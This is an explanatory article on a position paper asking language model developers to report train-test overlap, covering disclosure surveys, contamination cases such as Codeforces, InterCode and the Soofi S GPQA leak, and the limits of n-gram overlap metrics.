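# The call for language model developers to report train-test overlap

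## What the paper asks of developers, and why

A language model learns to produce text from a very large body of writing, called its training set. Developers and outside researchers test what the finished model can do by running it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called the test set, with a scoring rule that allows models to be compared. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming problems. A score of 86% on MMLU is useful mainly as evidence of how well the model would answer similar questions that aren't in any test. The score is much weaker evidence of this if the model saw the MMLU questions, and perhaps the answers, during training.

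In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) ask developers to publish their train-test overlap, which they define as the extent to which the test data also appears in the training data. The seven authors, all at Stanford University, released the paper in October 2024. A revised version, with *Position* added before the title, appeared in July 2025 as a spotlight position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. The last-named author, Percy Liang, also helped create HELM, a public suite of benchmarks, so the proposal comes partly from people who build tests.

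### Two parties, two sets

Before models were trained on web-scale text, the designer of an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set. A designer might collect ten thousand labelled sentences, hold back a thousand for testing, and tell everyone to train on the rest. Mistakes happened, but the designer had both sets and could compare them.

That arrangement ended when developers began to train on text from across the web. They now choose their own training data and often keep it private. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of how the company built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Benchmark designers, however, often post their test sets where anyone can download them. A developer can then see both the training data and the test, while a designer cannot see the training data and so cannot know whether it contains the test. This difference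 in access is hard to dispute, and it is the main argument for making developers responsible for reporting overlap.

Zhang and colleagues list three ways for test data to get into training data. People post test sets on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where a developer's web crawler collects them. Designers also build tests from material that was already public. For example, the reading test SQuAD uses passages from Wikipedia, so the training data of a model trained on Wikipedia includes those passages, even if it doesn't include the questions. Anyone who runs a test through a developer's interface also sends the questions to that developer, who may store them and train later models on them.

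These routes can leak different things. A copied test set often includes the answers, Wikipedia provides only the background text, and typed-in questions may arrive without answers. Closing one route leaves the others open. The makers of HELM contacted OpenAI to opt their test data out of training, but someone else could still post a copy, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*.

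Many researchers call any train-test overlap "contamination". Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, use that word for any exposure in training to examples similar or identical to those in the test. Zhang and colleagues prefer "overlap", partly because overlap is not necessarily bad, and they ultimately want to know how far a model generalises. The neutral word fits the evidence, since overlap does not always come with high scores. By OpenAI's count, both essay prompts in its version of the Graduate Record Examination's writing section were in GPT-4's training data, yet the model scored at around the 54th percentile. On the multiple-choice section of the Law School Admission Test, GPT-4 correctly answered 64% of the questions that matched its training data and 84% of those that did not. "Contamination" is more useful as a name for the harmful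 case, in which overlap, or some other access to the answers, lets a model score well without the ability the test is meant to measure.

### The demand

A developer that publishes a result on a public test set should also publish an overlap statistic for that test set, release the training data, or both. An overlap statistic is a number that measures how much of a test set appears in a particular model's training data. Releasing the data lets outsiders check for overlap themselves, with any test set.

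Zhang and colleagues ask developers to report overlap only for test results they choose to publish, and let them decide how to count it. Developers can put the figure in a transparency report or a model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a release. The proposal does not require them to keep overlap low or to withhold a score when overlap is high, and it does not cover results on private test sets.

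Zhang and colleagues first tried for a stricter, common protocol, under which every developer would run the same scripts on the same benchmarks. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the protocol did not gain wide adoption, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives to be transparent. The published version asks for less, presumably so that more developers will agree to it. As a result, two developers' figures may not be comparable, and a developer with an embarrassing overlap on some test can leave out both the figure and the score.

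### Trust, and the comparison with confidence intervals

Zhang and colleagues argue for the demand mainly on grounds of trust. They hold that nobody can interpret a score correctly without knowing the overlap, and that only 9 of the 30 models they surveyed came with enough information. The first claim is a little strong, since a score on questions written after a model's training ended hardly needs an overlap figure. On an older public test, though, a high score could come from ability or prior exposure, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone.

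An overlap figure is somewhat useful even when it comes from the developer, who has the most to gain from a good one, because it is a specific claim that other people can contradict. Researchers can probe the model from outside, or compare its score on a public test with its score on a private one, and Zhang and colleagues want them to use those methods to check what developers report. Developers can also learn something from measuring overlap. While checking GPT-4's training data, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark, and it left BIG-bench out of the published results. This is good evidence for the proposal, because the check changed what the company published.

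Zhang and colleagues liken the duty to a norm in statistics, where people who publish an estimate publish a confidence interval with it. Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. The usual 95% interval is

0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.75 ± 0.085,

or roughly 66.5% to 83.5%. It gives the reader an idea of how far the luck of the draw, in which questions the designer happened to include, could have moved the score. As a point about professional habit the comparison works. Whoever makes the claim supplies the qualification as a matter of course, and no outside body has to decide which results need one.

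The comparison with confidence intervals is weaker when it comes to what each figure tells a reader. A confidence interval is in the same units as the score, but an overlap statistic is not, and no standard formula converts one into the other. OpenAI found 25% of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data; the model scored 67.0% on the full set and 65.6% on the remaining problems. A reader who knew only the 25% could not have guessed whether the correction was one point or twenty. Anyone can also recompute a confidence interval from the score and the number of questions, but nobody outside the company can recompute the overlap unless the company releases the data. For HumanEval, OpenAI gave both the overlap and the score without the overlapping problems, which is much closer to a confidence interval than the overlap alone, and it would have been reasonable to demand both.

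### Codeforces

Zhang and colleagues draw on three episodes, all involving models that developers have since replaced. The earliest concerns Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the engineer Horace He tested it on problems from the site's easy category. It solved 10 of 10 from before 2021 and 0 of 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, even though it had no internet access.

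Twenty problems is a small sample, and the recent ones might have been harder. Roberts and colleagues addressed both concerns. They ran GPT-4 on Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and fitted a regression to the share of test cases that its code passed. The predictors were each problem's difficulty and how often it appeared on GitHub, and the regression allowed both effects to differ before and after the training cutoff. More appearances on GitHub were associated with a higher pass rate only for problems from before the cutoff. If widely copied problems were just easier for GPT-4, the association should have held after the cutoff too. Exposure in training is by far the most likely explanation.

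So GPT-4 had memorised old Codeforces problems, at least in part, but reporting train-test overlap might not have exposed this. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on 10 recent contests, with ten attempts per problem, and reported a rating of 392, below the fifth percentile. It put contamination at 0%, which may well have been right, since the problems were recent. Zhang and colleagues mistakenly say that OpenAI announced state-of-the-art performance on Codeforces with no contamination, and that the comparison of old and new problems later discredited the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the memorisation did not affect OpenAI's Codeforces result. Horace He's discovery concerned older problems, on which OpenAI had published no score, so the proposal would not have required it to report overlap for them.

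GPT-4 also passes Zhang and colleagues' survey, with overlap analysis for 6 of the 8 public test sets they counted. Their most striking example is therefore a developer that had largely done what they ask. An overlap figure helps only if it covers the problems in dispute and comes from a sound search. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted the search, because OpenAI looked for exact fragments of each question, which would miss a problem with the names and numbers changed.

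Later models do well on contest problems too new for them to have memorised. LiveCodeBench Pro collects problems when a contest opens, before solutions appear online. OpenAI's o4-mini reached a rating of 1793 on this benchmark with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*.

### Capture the Flag

In a Capture the Flag exercise, a player exploits a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for its Claude models in cybersecurity. In less than a year, Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of the challenges in InterCode, a public collection at high-school level, to nearly all. Days later, Kevin Meng of the AI research lab Transluce reported that Claude 3.5 had memorised answers.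 Some InterCode tasks were faulty; one required a download in an environment without internet access. A correct answer to a task that is impossible as set is a strong sign that the model already had the answer.

The proposal is more useful here. Anthropic had published no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and InterCode is the kind of public test the proposal covers. A search of the training data might well have found the challenges or a walkthrough of them, depending on the search method. A flag is a short string that can appear on a page without the wording of the task, and a method like OpenAI's, which compared questions but not answers, could miss such a page.

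A model's progress can still be real even if it has memorised some answers. Anthropic stated in the same post that it had written additional challenges to keep them out of the training data, which Zhang and colleagues do not mention. The company gave no scores on those challenges, so readers could not check the results. Live competition provided better evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and placed 297th of 10,460 teams in PicoCTF 2025, a contest for high-school students held that March. The UK's AI Security Institute found further improvement on Capture the Flag challenges when it tested a 2026 model (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

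The InterCode scores had other faults that no overlap figure would reveal. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* reports that the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 68.6% to 78% once the test environment included some software packages that had been missing. Answers can also leak during a test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that AI agents had found a solution to a task in Cybench, another public Capture the Flag benchmark, in a configuration file they could access by accident.

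### The accusation about o3

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 with a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation. A post on the forum LessWrong, which Zhang and colleagues cite, charged that o3 had "cheated" because OpenAI had trained it on ARC-AGI puzzles. The reply was that those puzzles came from the set the benchmark's organisers publish for training, and that the scored puzzles were different.

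Both sides could be right about the facts, because they disagree over how much practice on problems closely related to those on a test is fair. Even an overlap statistic of zero for the scored puzzles could leave that dispute unresolved. Zhang and colleagues allow that the idea of overlap could extend beyond shared text to whole tasks or domains. A measure of that kind would bear on o3, but it goes well beyond what the paper asks developers to report.

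## How many developers report overlap, in 2024 and since

To support their call for reporting, Zhang and colleagues picked one flagship language model from each of 30 developers and looked for anything its developer had published about train-test overlap. Nine models met a lenient standard. In 2025, a team that included some of the same researchers applied a stricter one to 13 companies, and none met it.

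### The 2024 survey

The team took most of the developers from HELM's MMLU leaderboard and added others it considered important. They included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and research groups such as EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. For each developer, the team chose the latest flagship model with published results on public benchmarks. It left out developers without such results, including Baidu, and ignored results released after 1 September 2024, its deadline for developers to send more information.

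This way of choosing models may have helped OpenAI. Its newer model, GPT-4o, already had a system card (a document on a model's testing and risks) but no technical paper, so the survey covered GPT-4 instead. OpenAI's pass is therefore based on a report from March 2023.

The team collected the papers, technical reports and web pages for each model and listed every public benchmark with a published result. It then read the documents and searched them for "contamination", "overlap" and "gram". The last term catches "n-gram", a run of n consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words), which developers use to search for shared text. A model passed if its training data was public, or if the developer gave reasonably specific overlap figures and clearly described how it got them. Removing test material from the training data counted as implicitly reporting zero overlap.

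The team wrote to every developer that failed and invited it to point out missed disclosures or publish new ones. This makes the count of failures fairly trustworthy, because developers had good reason to mention any disclosure that a keyword search had missed.

Four models passed because their training data was open: EleutherAI's Pythia, OLMo from the research institute AI2, Together AI's RedPajama-INCITE and BigCode's StarCoder 2. Five passed because of published analysis: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple's models for Apple Intelligence. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro failed because Google gave too little detail about its method. For the other 20, which included models from Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, the team found no analysis. The total of 21 failures matches the 21 zeros in Zhang and colleagues' table, but not the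 23 they give in their text.

Three of the nine developers that passed did so in response to the letters. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, ran the researchers' script over its training data and published the results. Alibaba added an overlap analysis to its technical report. Apple specified which benchmarks it had filtered out of its training data. Only 6 of the 30 developers had passed before the letters. It is encouraging that three of the other 24 then passed, given how little effort the letters took, but 21 had the same opportunity and still failed.

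### How low the bar was

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues considered the developers' methods too inconsistent and opaque to grade, so they gave careful and careless searches the same pass. A developer could also pass without covering every test on which it had published a score. OpenAI had analysed 6 of 8 public test sets and Alibaba 8 of 14. Apple had filtered its data against 12 of the 24 benchmarks on which it had results, but not against HumanEval or the mathematics test MATH. Meta gave figures for 15 test sets, but not for MMLU or HumanEval.

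Writer had the best coverage. It reported overlap for all nine public test sets on which it had published results. It checked 27 test sets in total and found some overlap with 13, including HumanEval and MATH.

Some of the missing overlap figures probably matter little. Alibaba's six omissions include MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlignBench, where a judge grades open-ended answers and there is no answer key to memorise. They also include LiveCodeBench, which dates its problems so that evaluators can pick recent ones. A missing figure for HumanEval matters more, because that test is small and widely copied. There is no sign that any developer left out its worst results, but readers can't rule this out when developers choose which tests to cover.

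The four models that passed because of their open data have stronger passes in one respect, because readers don't have to rely on the developer's own analysis. But someone still has to search the training sets, which often run to several terabytes. These four were research models, some of them small, and not the ones behind the most popular chatbots. For the models that most people used, the survey found either no analysis or a partial one that readers had to take on trust.

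### The Transparency Index in 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies each year on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added a question on train-test overlap and cited the position paper as a reason. The new question tests whether companies had taken up the proposal, but it is not independent support for it, because Klyman, Bommasani and Liang worked on both projects.

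The question is whether the developer measures and discloses the overlap between its training set and the data it uses to evaluate capabilities. To earn the point, a developer must report overlap "with every capability evaluation for which the developer reports results" and describe its general method. The scoring guide includes an invented example of a passing answer, a short paragraph that names a matching procedure and gives an overlap percentage for each of four tests, such as 1.6% for HumanEval.

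This test is much harder to pass than the one in 2024. Partial coverage is not enough, and the rule does not mention open training data as an alternative. Wan and colleagues concluded that no company adequately disclosed overlap.

| Company | Model in the 2024 survey | Result in 2024 | Model in the 2025 Index | Overlap point in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.5 | Fail | Jamba-1.6 | 0 |
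| Alibaba | Qwen2 | Pass | Qwen 3 | 0 |
| Amazon | Titan Text Express | Fail | Nova Premier | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Fail | Claude 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM | Fail | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fail | Gemini 2.5 | 0 |
| IBM | Granite | Fail | Granite 3.3 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | Pass | Llama 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Not surveyed | – | Midjourney V7 | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | Fail | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 |
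| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Pass | o3 | 0 |
| Writer | Palmyra X V3 | Pass | Palmyra X5 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | Fail | Grok 3 | 0 |

The fall from nine to zero does not show that reporting collapsed, because the two counts cover different developers and apply different rules. The Index covers only companies, which excludes AI2 and EleutherAI, and it did not score Together AI. Apple declined to take part. Most of the developers that passed in 2024 would also have failed the stricter rule. Of the five developers that published an analysis that year, probably only Writer would have met it.

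OpenAI took the clearest step backwards. It had published an overlap analysis covering most of GPT-4's public tests, but the entry for o3 in the *OpenAI Transparency Report* is "Not disclosed", although OpenAI took part in the Index and submitted its own report. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* comes from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which publishes the Index. OpenAI did cite o3's scores, including 71% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and an average of 88.8% on MMLU across 13 languages. Writer's result is nearly as discouraging, because the company had already searched for overlap once, with a script that anyone can use, and still did not earn the point for its next flagship model.

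IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, the highest score in the Index's history, but it failed this question too. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, the company states that it had not measured overlap for its Granite 3 models. It promised to include the figures in a technical report on Granite 4, using a process similar to that of Tülu 3, an openly documented project from AI2. IBM also estimates in the report that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million to build, and it breaks down its model team by department. IBM probably had not made measuring overlap a priority, even though Zhang and colleagues had written to it after Granite failed their survey. It is unlikely to have been hiding a figure, since it was willing to publish details of its costs and staffing.

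Despite its score of zero, IBM also partly meets the other request from Zhang and colleagues, for open training data. It lists the datasets used to train Granite and links to the public ones, so an outsider could download those and search them for test data. That search would miss any test data in the datasets IBM put together itself, which are not public.

Of the companies Stanford CRFM contacted for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The average score fell from 58 to 41, though part of the drop may be because over half of the questions were new.

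### Documents from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined individual test results instead of companies. It started with 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 papers introducing benchmarks and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the study read each document. They looked only at the first capability score in the main text and recorded any information the document gave about possible contamination of that score. Three documents turned out not to qualify, so the disclosure rates are based on the other 38.

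One of the items was direct contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the training data. A document got full marks if it described a search for overlap, a genuinely held-out test set or a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find copies of a test and remove them. Meeting any one of these criteria is much easier than publishing an overlap statistic. Even so, only two documents (5%), both benchmark papers, got full marks, and eight (21%) mentioned direct contamination at all. None of the 12 system cards mentioned it for the score in question.

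The zero for system cards shows that a reader who looks at the first score in one of these cards won't learn whether the model had seen the questions. It does not show that developers never discuss contamination. A card may report dozens of tests, and Angulo and colleagues did not count checks applied to other tests in the same card. The 12 cards also came from only four organisations, each of which tends to reuse its own template.

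The coders often disagreed, too. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the study's eight items. For direct contamination it was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.63, although the coders gave the same code 69% of the time. Kappa can be low when nearly every document gets the same code, which explains the two items that scored 0.00. On a related measure less sensitive to this, direct contamination scored 0.68, above the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance.

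Much of the disagreement was over whether a disclosure was complete or partial, so the finding that most documents contain nothing about train-test overlap is more reliable than the 5% figure. After the team saved the agreement statistics, one of the study's designers settled the disputed cases.

Developers sometimes describe overlap in words instead of reporting a number. Anthropic (2025) corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had said that the company used only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle benchmark central to the accusation about o3, for training. The company had actually trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and public test sets. Its published scores came from a semi-private set that it did not train on.

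This is arguably better than a percentage, because it identifies which puzzles the model practised on and which ones produced the score, as people had wanted to know about o3. The proposal would not have required it, since the scored puzzles were not a public test set. The correction also shows a weakness of relying on developers' own accounts, because Anthropic at first described its own training data incorrectly, in a way that made the overlap look smaller. To its credit, the company published the correction.

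General descriptions of training data are much less useful for assessing train-test overlap. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, lists public internet data, data from partners, and data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Any of those categories could contain a benchmark.

Under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI (2026) published a summary of GPT-5.2's training content, last updated in July 2026. The summary covers the types and quantities of data, but this isn't enough to determine train-test overlap, since two training sets can match on both and still differ in whether they contain MMLU. OpenAI also applies the same disclosures to later releases in the model's lifecycle, whereas an overlap statistic applies to only one model and one test, and can change whenever the developer adds data.

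The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Wan and colleagues found that its signatories scored slightly higher on the Index overall, mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models, but none earned the overlap point. This is weak evidence about the code's eventual effect, because the Index scored models that were already flagships in May 2025.

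### Why so few report

Secrecy only partly explains why more developers don't report overlap. An overlap statistic reveals very little about a training set, and Zhang and colleagues designed their original protocol to protect confidentiality. The developer would run the matching script on its own machines and share only a score for each test question. The researchers would then publish only a combined figure for each test set. Almost all the developers involved were willing to share scores on these terms, provided they could leave out which question each score belonged to. One was also willing to share the matching text.

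The effort required is a better explanation for some companies. Searching terabytes of text takes computing time and an engineer's attention, and one company declined to take part in the Index at all because its team was too busy. Effort is unlikely to be what stops the largest developers, because they already process all of this text before training on it, and searching it for a few dozen tests adds little work.

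The more serious obstacle is probably that honest reporting makes a developer look worse than silence does. Writer's published analysis showed overlap with 13 test sets. A competitor that published no analysis had no such public record, though its overlap may have been as high or higher. Publishing gains a developer a little credibility if the overlap is low, but casts doubt on its own score if the overlap is high. Silence is safer as long as most competitors stay silent and customers don't object.

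The Index gives companies little reason to report overlap, since it is worth one point in 100 and IBM set a record score without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all landed in the middle. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, were considerably more open, which suggests that some customers reward transparency. But none of those three reported overlap adequately, so their customers are apparently not asking about it.

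Zhang and colleagues hoped that incentives would grow as more people became aware of the problem. Wan and colleagues are more pessimistic. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where companies disclose least, and they think governments should consider intervening on those topics. The record since 2024 fits the pessimistic view better. The three developers that added information in 2024 did so after researchers wrote to them directly, and two of them, Alibaba and Writer, fell short again with their next flagship model.

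Angulo and colleagues propose that each published score come with a short form they have written, which would take developers less work than a full analysis. "Unknown" is an acceptable answer on the form as long as the reporter gives a reason: nobody could check, nobody did check, or the information is confidential. IBM's answer on Granite 3 would easily fit the second reason. OpenAI's "Not disclosed" could mean that it never measured the overlap in o3's training data or that it measured the overlap and kept the result to itself, and on the form the company would have to say which. Outsiders could not verify that answer, but later evidence might contradict it, as it might contradict an overlap figure.

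## How overlap is computed, and what the figure misses

### A protocol for private data

Zhang and colleagues first tried to establish a shared protocol that lets a developer search its own training data and send back only scores. The outside party publishes the tests and a script. The script scores each question and its reference answer separately, by how much of the text also appears in the training data. The outside party later combines the developer's scores into figures for each test set.

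The search takes nearly all the computation. Combining the scores takes little, so the outside party can try several methods without asking for another search.

Zhang and colleagues think the protocol failed to spread because developers had little incentive to use it. A shared script probably makes the incentives worse, because it lets readers rank developers by overlap. Another problem was practical: some changes to the protocol required a new search. One developer ran an early version that recorded only whether each question had a match, and the researchers never managed to get it rerun.

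### Three ways to count a match

The script cuts every test question into n-grams and stores them in a table. It then goes through the training data once and marks each stored n-gram that it finds there. Zhang and colleagues define three metrics on the result:

- *Binary overlap* is 1 if the question shares at least one n-gram with the training data, and 0 otherwise.
- *Jaccard overlap* is the number of the question's n-grams that appear in the training data, divided by the number of n-grams in the question.
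- *Token overlap* is the number of the question's tokens that belong to at least one matching n-gram, divided by the number of tokens in the question.

Their example is the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics", with each word as one token and n = 3. The sentence has 12 tokens, so it contains 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 three-token runs. Suppose three of these are in the training data: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". Binary overlap is 1 and Jaccard overlap is 3/10. The first two runs share two tokens, so together they cover four, and the third covers three more. Token overlap is therefore 7/12.

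The name "Jaccard" is misleading here. The standard Jaccard index divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets, which would give a number close to zero for any question compared with trillions of tokens of training text. Dividing by the number of n-grams in the question is the sensible choice, but a reader who knows the standard index could easily misread the result.

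In practice, Zhang and colleagues set n to 13, the most common choice among the developers they reviewed. Their example sentence is too short to contain a 13-gram, so the script would miss it no matter how often it appeared in the training data. Short questions and answers have the same problem.

The last step labels a question's overlap "possible" if the binary score is 1 for either the question or its reference answer, and the protocol reports the counts for questions and answers separately. Overlap is "likely" only if both have a token overlap of at least 0.8. A score of 7/12, about 0.58, is well below that threshold. Under these definitions, a question whose reference answer is a single number can never have likely overlap, even if the training data includes the full question and answer.

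### Why developers' figures can't be compared

Without a shared protocol, each developer uses its own rule. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each test question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared in the training data. For Llama 3.1, Meta searched for 8-grams and counted a question as contaminated if the share of its tokens inside matching 8-grams passed a threshold. For each test, Meta chose the threshold that gave the largest significant estimate of how much overlap had raised the score.

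Alibaba removed text from Qwen2's training data if it matched a test question on 13-grams and also shared a common subsequence with it, meaning a series of tokens in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The subsequence had to include at least 13 tokens and at least 60% of the shorter text. To check Qwen2's scores, Alibaba then set aside every test question with any matching 13-gram, regardless of the subsequence.

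Suppose a question of 60 tokens, or 240 characters without spaces, matches the training data only in a stock phrase of 15 tokens, or 60 characters. Alibaba's check counts the question as contaminated. Under the Stanford protocol its token overlap is 15/60, so overlap is possible but not likely. Meta counts it only if the threshold for that test is 25% or lower. OpenAI draws three random 50-character strings from the question and counts it only if at least one falls entirely inside the phrase. Each string has 191 possible starting positions, 11 of which put it inside the phrase, so with independent draws the chance is about 16%. A test made up of such questions would have an overlap of 100% by Alibaba's rule and about 16% by OpenAI's, on identical training data.

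Meta's figures for different tests aren't comparable with each other either, because the threshold changes from test to test. Zhang and colleagues also found that some developers changed their method from one model to the next without a clear reason.

### Harmless matches

Even a consistent figure may mislead, because shared text is a poor guide to whether a model has seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues found good evidence of this when they ran their script on the Pile, an open training set from EleutherAI, and examined the matches. For the coding test HumanEval, the matches included a list of the digits spelled out from zero to nine and part of a definition of prime numbers. One match for a reading comprehension test was a line from a novel, and one for a test on product data was the full name of a camera lens. For the mathematics test MATH, one match was a sum from an actual question.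 Only the MATH match is a leak, but binary overlap counts all of them equally.

This makes Writer's disclosure of overlap with 13 test sets look less damaging. Two of the 13, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, consist of news articles to summarise, so overlap there may show only that Writer trained on news.

Multiple-choice tests also produce false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two algebra questions that each ask whether a pair of statements is true. The statements differ, but an n-gram search matches the questions because their four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on) are identical.

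Even a match on a stock phrase can be informative. Law School Admission Test questions often ask which option "could be a complete and accurate list", and Zhang and colleagues point out that finding this wording in the training data suggests the data contains such questions. Someone reading the matches can infer this, but not from the overlap percentage alone.

### Paraphrases and near-copies

Missed copies are worse because they make a contaminated score look clean. Yang and colleagues had a language model repeatedly reword test questions until an n-gram search no longer found them, then trained Llama 2 and CodeLlama models on the results. The score of the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions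 and options raised its MMLU score to 80.9%. CodeLlama 13B scored 81.1% on HumanEval, above GPT-4's 67.0%.

These models are long out of date, and their exposure to the reworded test was extreme. For MMLU, they went through it 16 times at the very end of training. The experiment proves that reworded questions can inflate a score without being caught by an n-gram search, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. To find out, Yang and colleagues searched real training sets with a better method and found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. Model-written training data is now common, so accidental rewordings are probably a bigger risk than they were in 2023.

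A smaller n catches more overlap but does not solve the problem. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the new models could still finish up to 40% of the passages. When they removed any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could still finish about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. For every remaining passage they looked up, they found near-copies that the search had missed. Unrelated English texts also often share five-token runs, so a developer that reported these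 as overlap would mostly be reporting stock phrases.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a developer could cheat. They made up to 2,000 altered copies of a new text, in one version replacing about half the tokens with random ones, and briefly trained existing models on them. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original word for word. The paper, which Percy Liang also co-wrote, recommends that developers report other metrics alongside n-gram overlap.

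### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, reworded test questions turned up, apparently by accident, in the training data of Soofi S, an open model for German and English built by a publicly funded German consortium. One of its training datasets was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Shortly after the release, people looking through the published dataset noticed that it also contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and machine-translated German.

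Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding and explained its cause in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. GPQA has no practice questions, and its designers published the whole test as a single file with the default label "train". The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included GPQA. The same mistake had let in three other tests, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

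Nothing looked wrong during training. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, climbed gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 in the phase that included the dataset, while its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and its score on the science and mathematics parts of MMLU by 9.0. Some of the rise on GPQA may well be real, but measuring how much would require training a second model on clean data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the first version of the report put the model 9.6 points ahead of an Nvidia model of the same design on GPQA-Diamond. The consortium withdrew its GPQA results.

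The case is strong evidence for open training data, one half of the proposal, and The Decoder reports that project members drew the same lesson. The case is much weaker evidence for the other half, reporting overlap statistics, because n-gram overlap could have been low for questions that someone had already reworded. The consortium now screens its training data for n-gram overlap with its tests, which has the same weakness. It has also added a list of approved data, drawn up from each benchmark's original publication, which addresses the actual cause.

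### When overlap raises a score

Even when a test question really is in the training data, it may not affect the score. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training data a known number of times. They compared accuracy on those questions with accuracy on 10,000 questions they had left out.

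Larger models gained more from the same exposure. With 7 billion tokens of training text and four copies of each question, a model with 124 million parameters gained 5 percentage points and one with 1.6 billion gained 20. More copies also raised scores. A model with 774 million parameters scored 49% on unseen questions, 65% on those that appeared four times in its training text and 96% on those that appeared 144 times.

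Training on more text reduced the advantage a model gained from having seen the test questions. Bordt and colleagues measured the amount of text against the Chinchilla rule of thumb, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. At twice that amount, including each test question 12 times raised the smallest model's score by 18 points. At 15 times that amount, the gain was too small to detect. In another run, they inserted the questions early and then continued with fresh text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, even questions the model had seen 144 times gave it no advantage. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead, some of the advantage remained.

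They found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Adding four copies of four benchmarks partway through training raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Many current models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so a few copies early in training probably matter little. Copies near the end are more worrying because little new text follows them. Developers tend to save their best data for the end, including benchmark-style exercises, and the GPQA questions entered Soofi S in that phase. Bordt and colleagues used exact copies and did not study the later stages in which developers tune a model to follow instructions, where the risk is probably highest.

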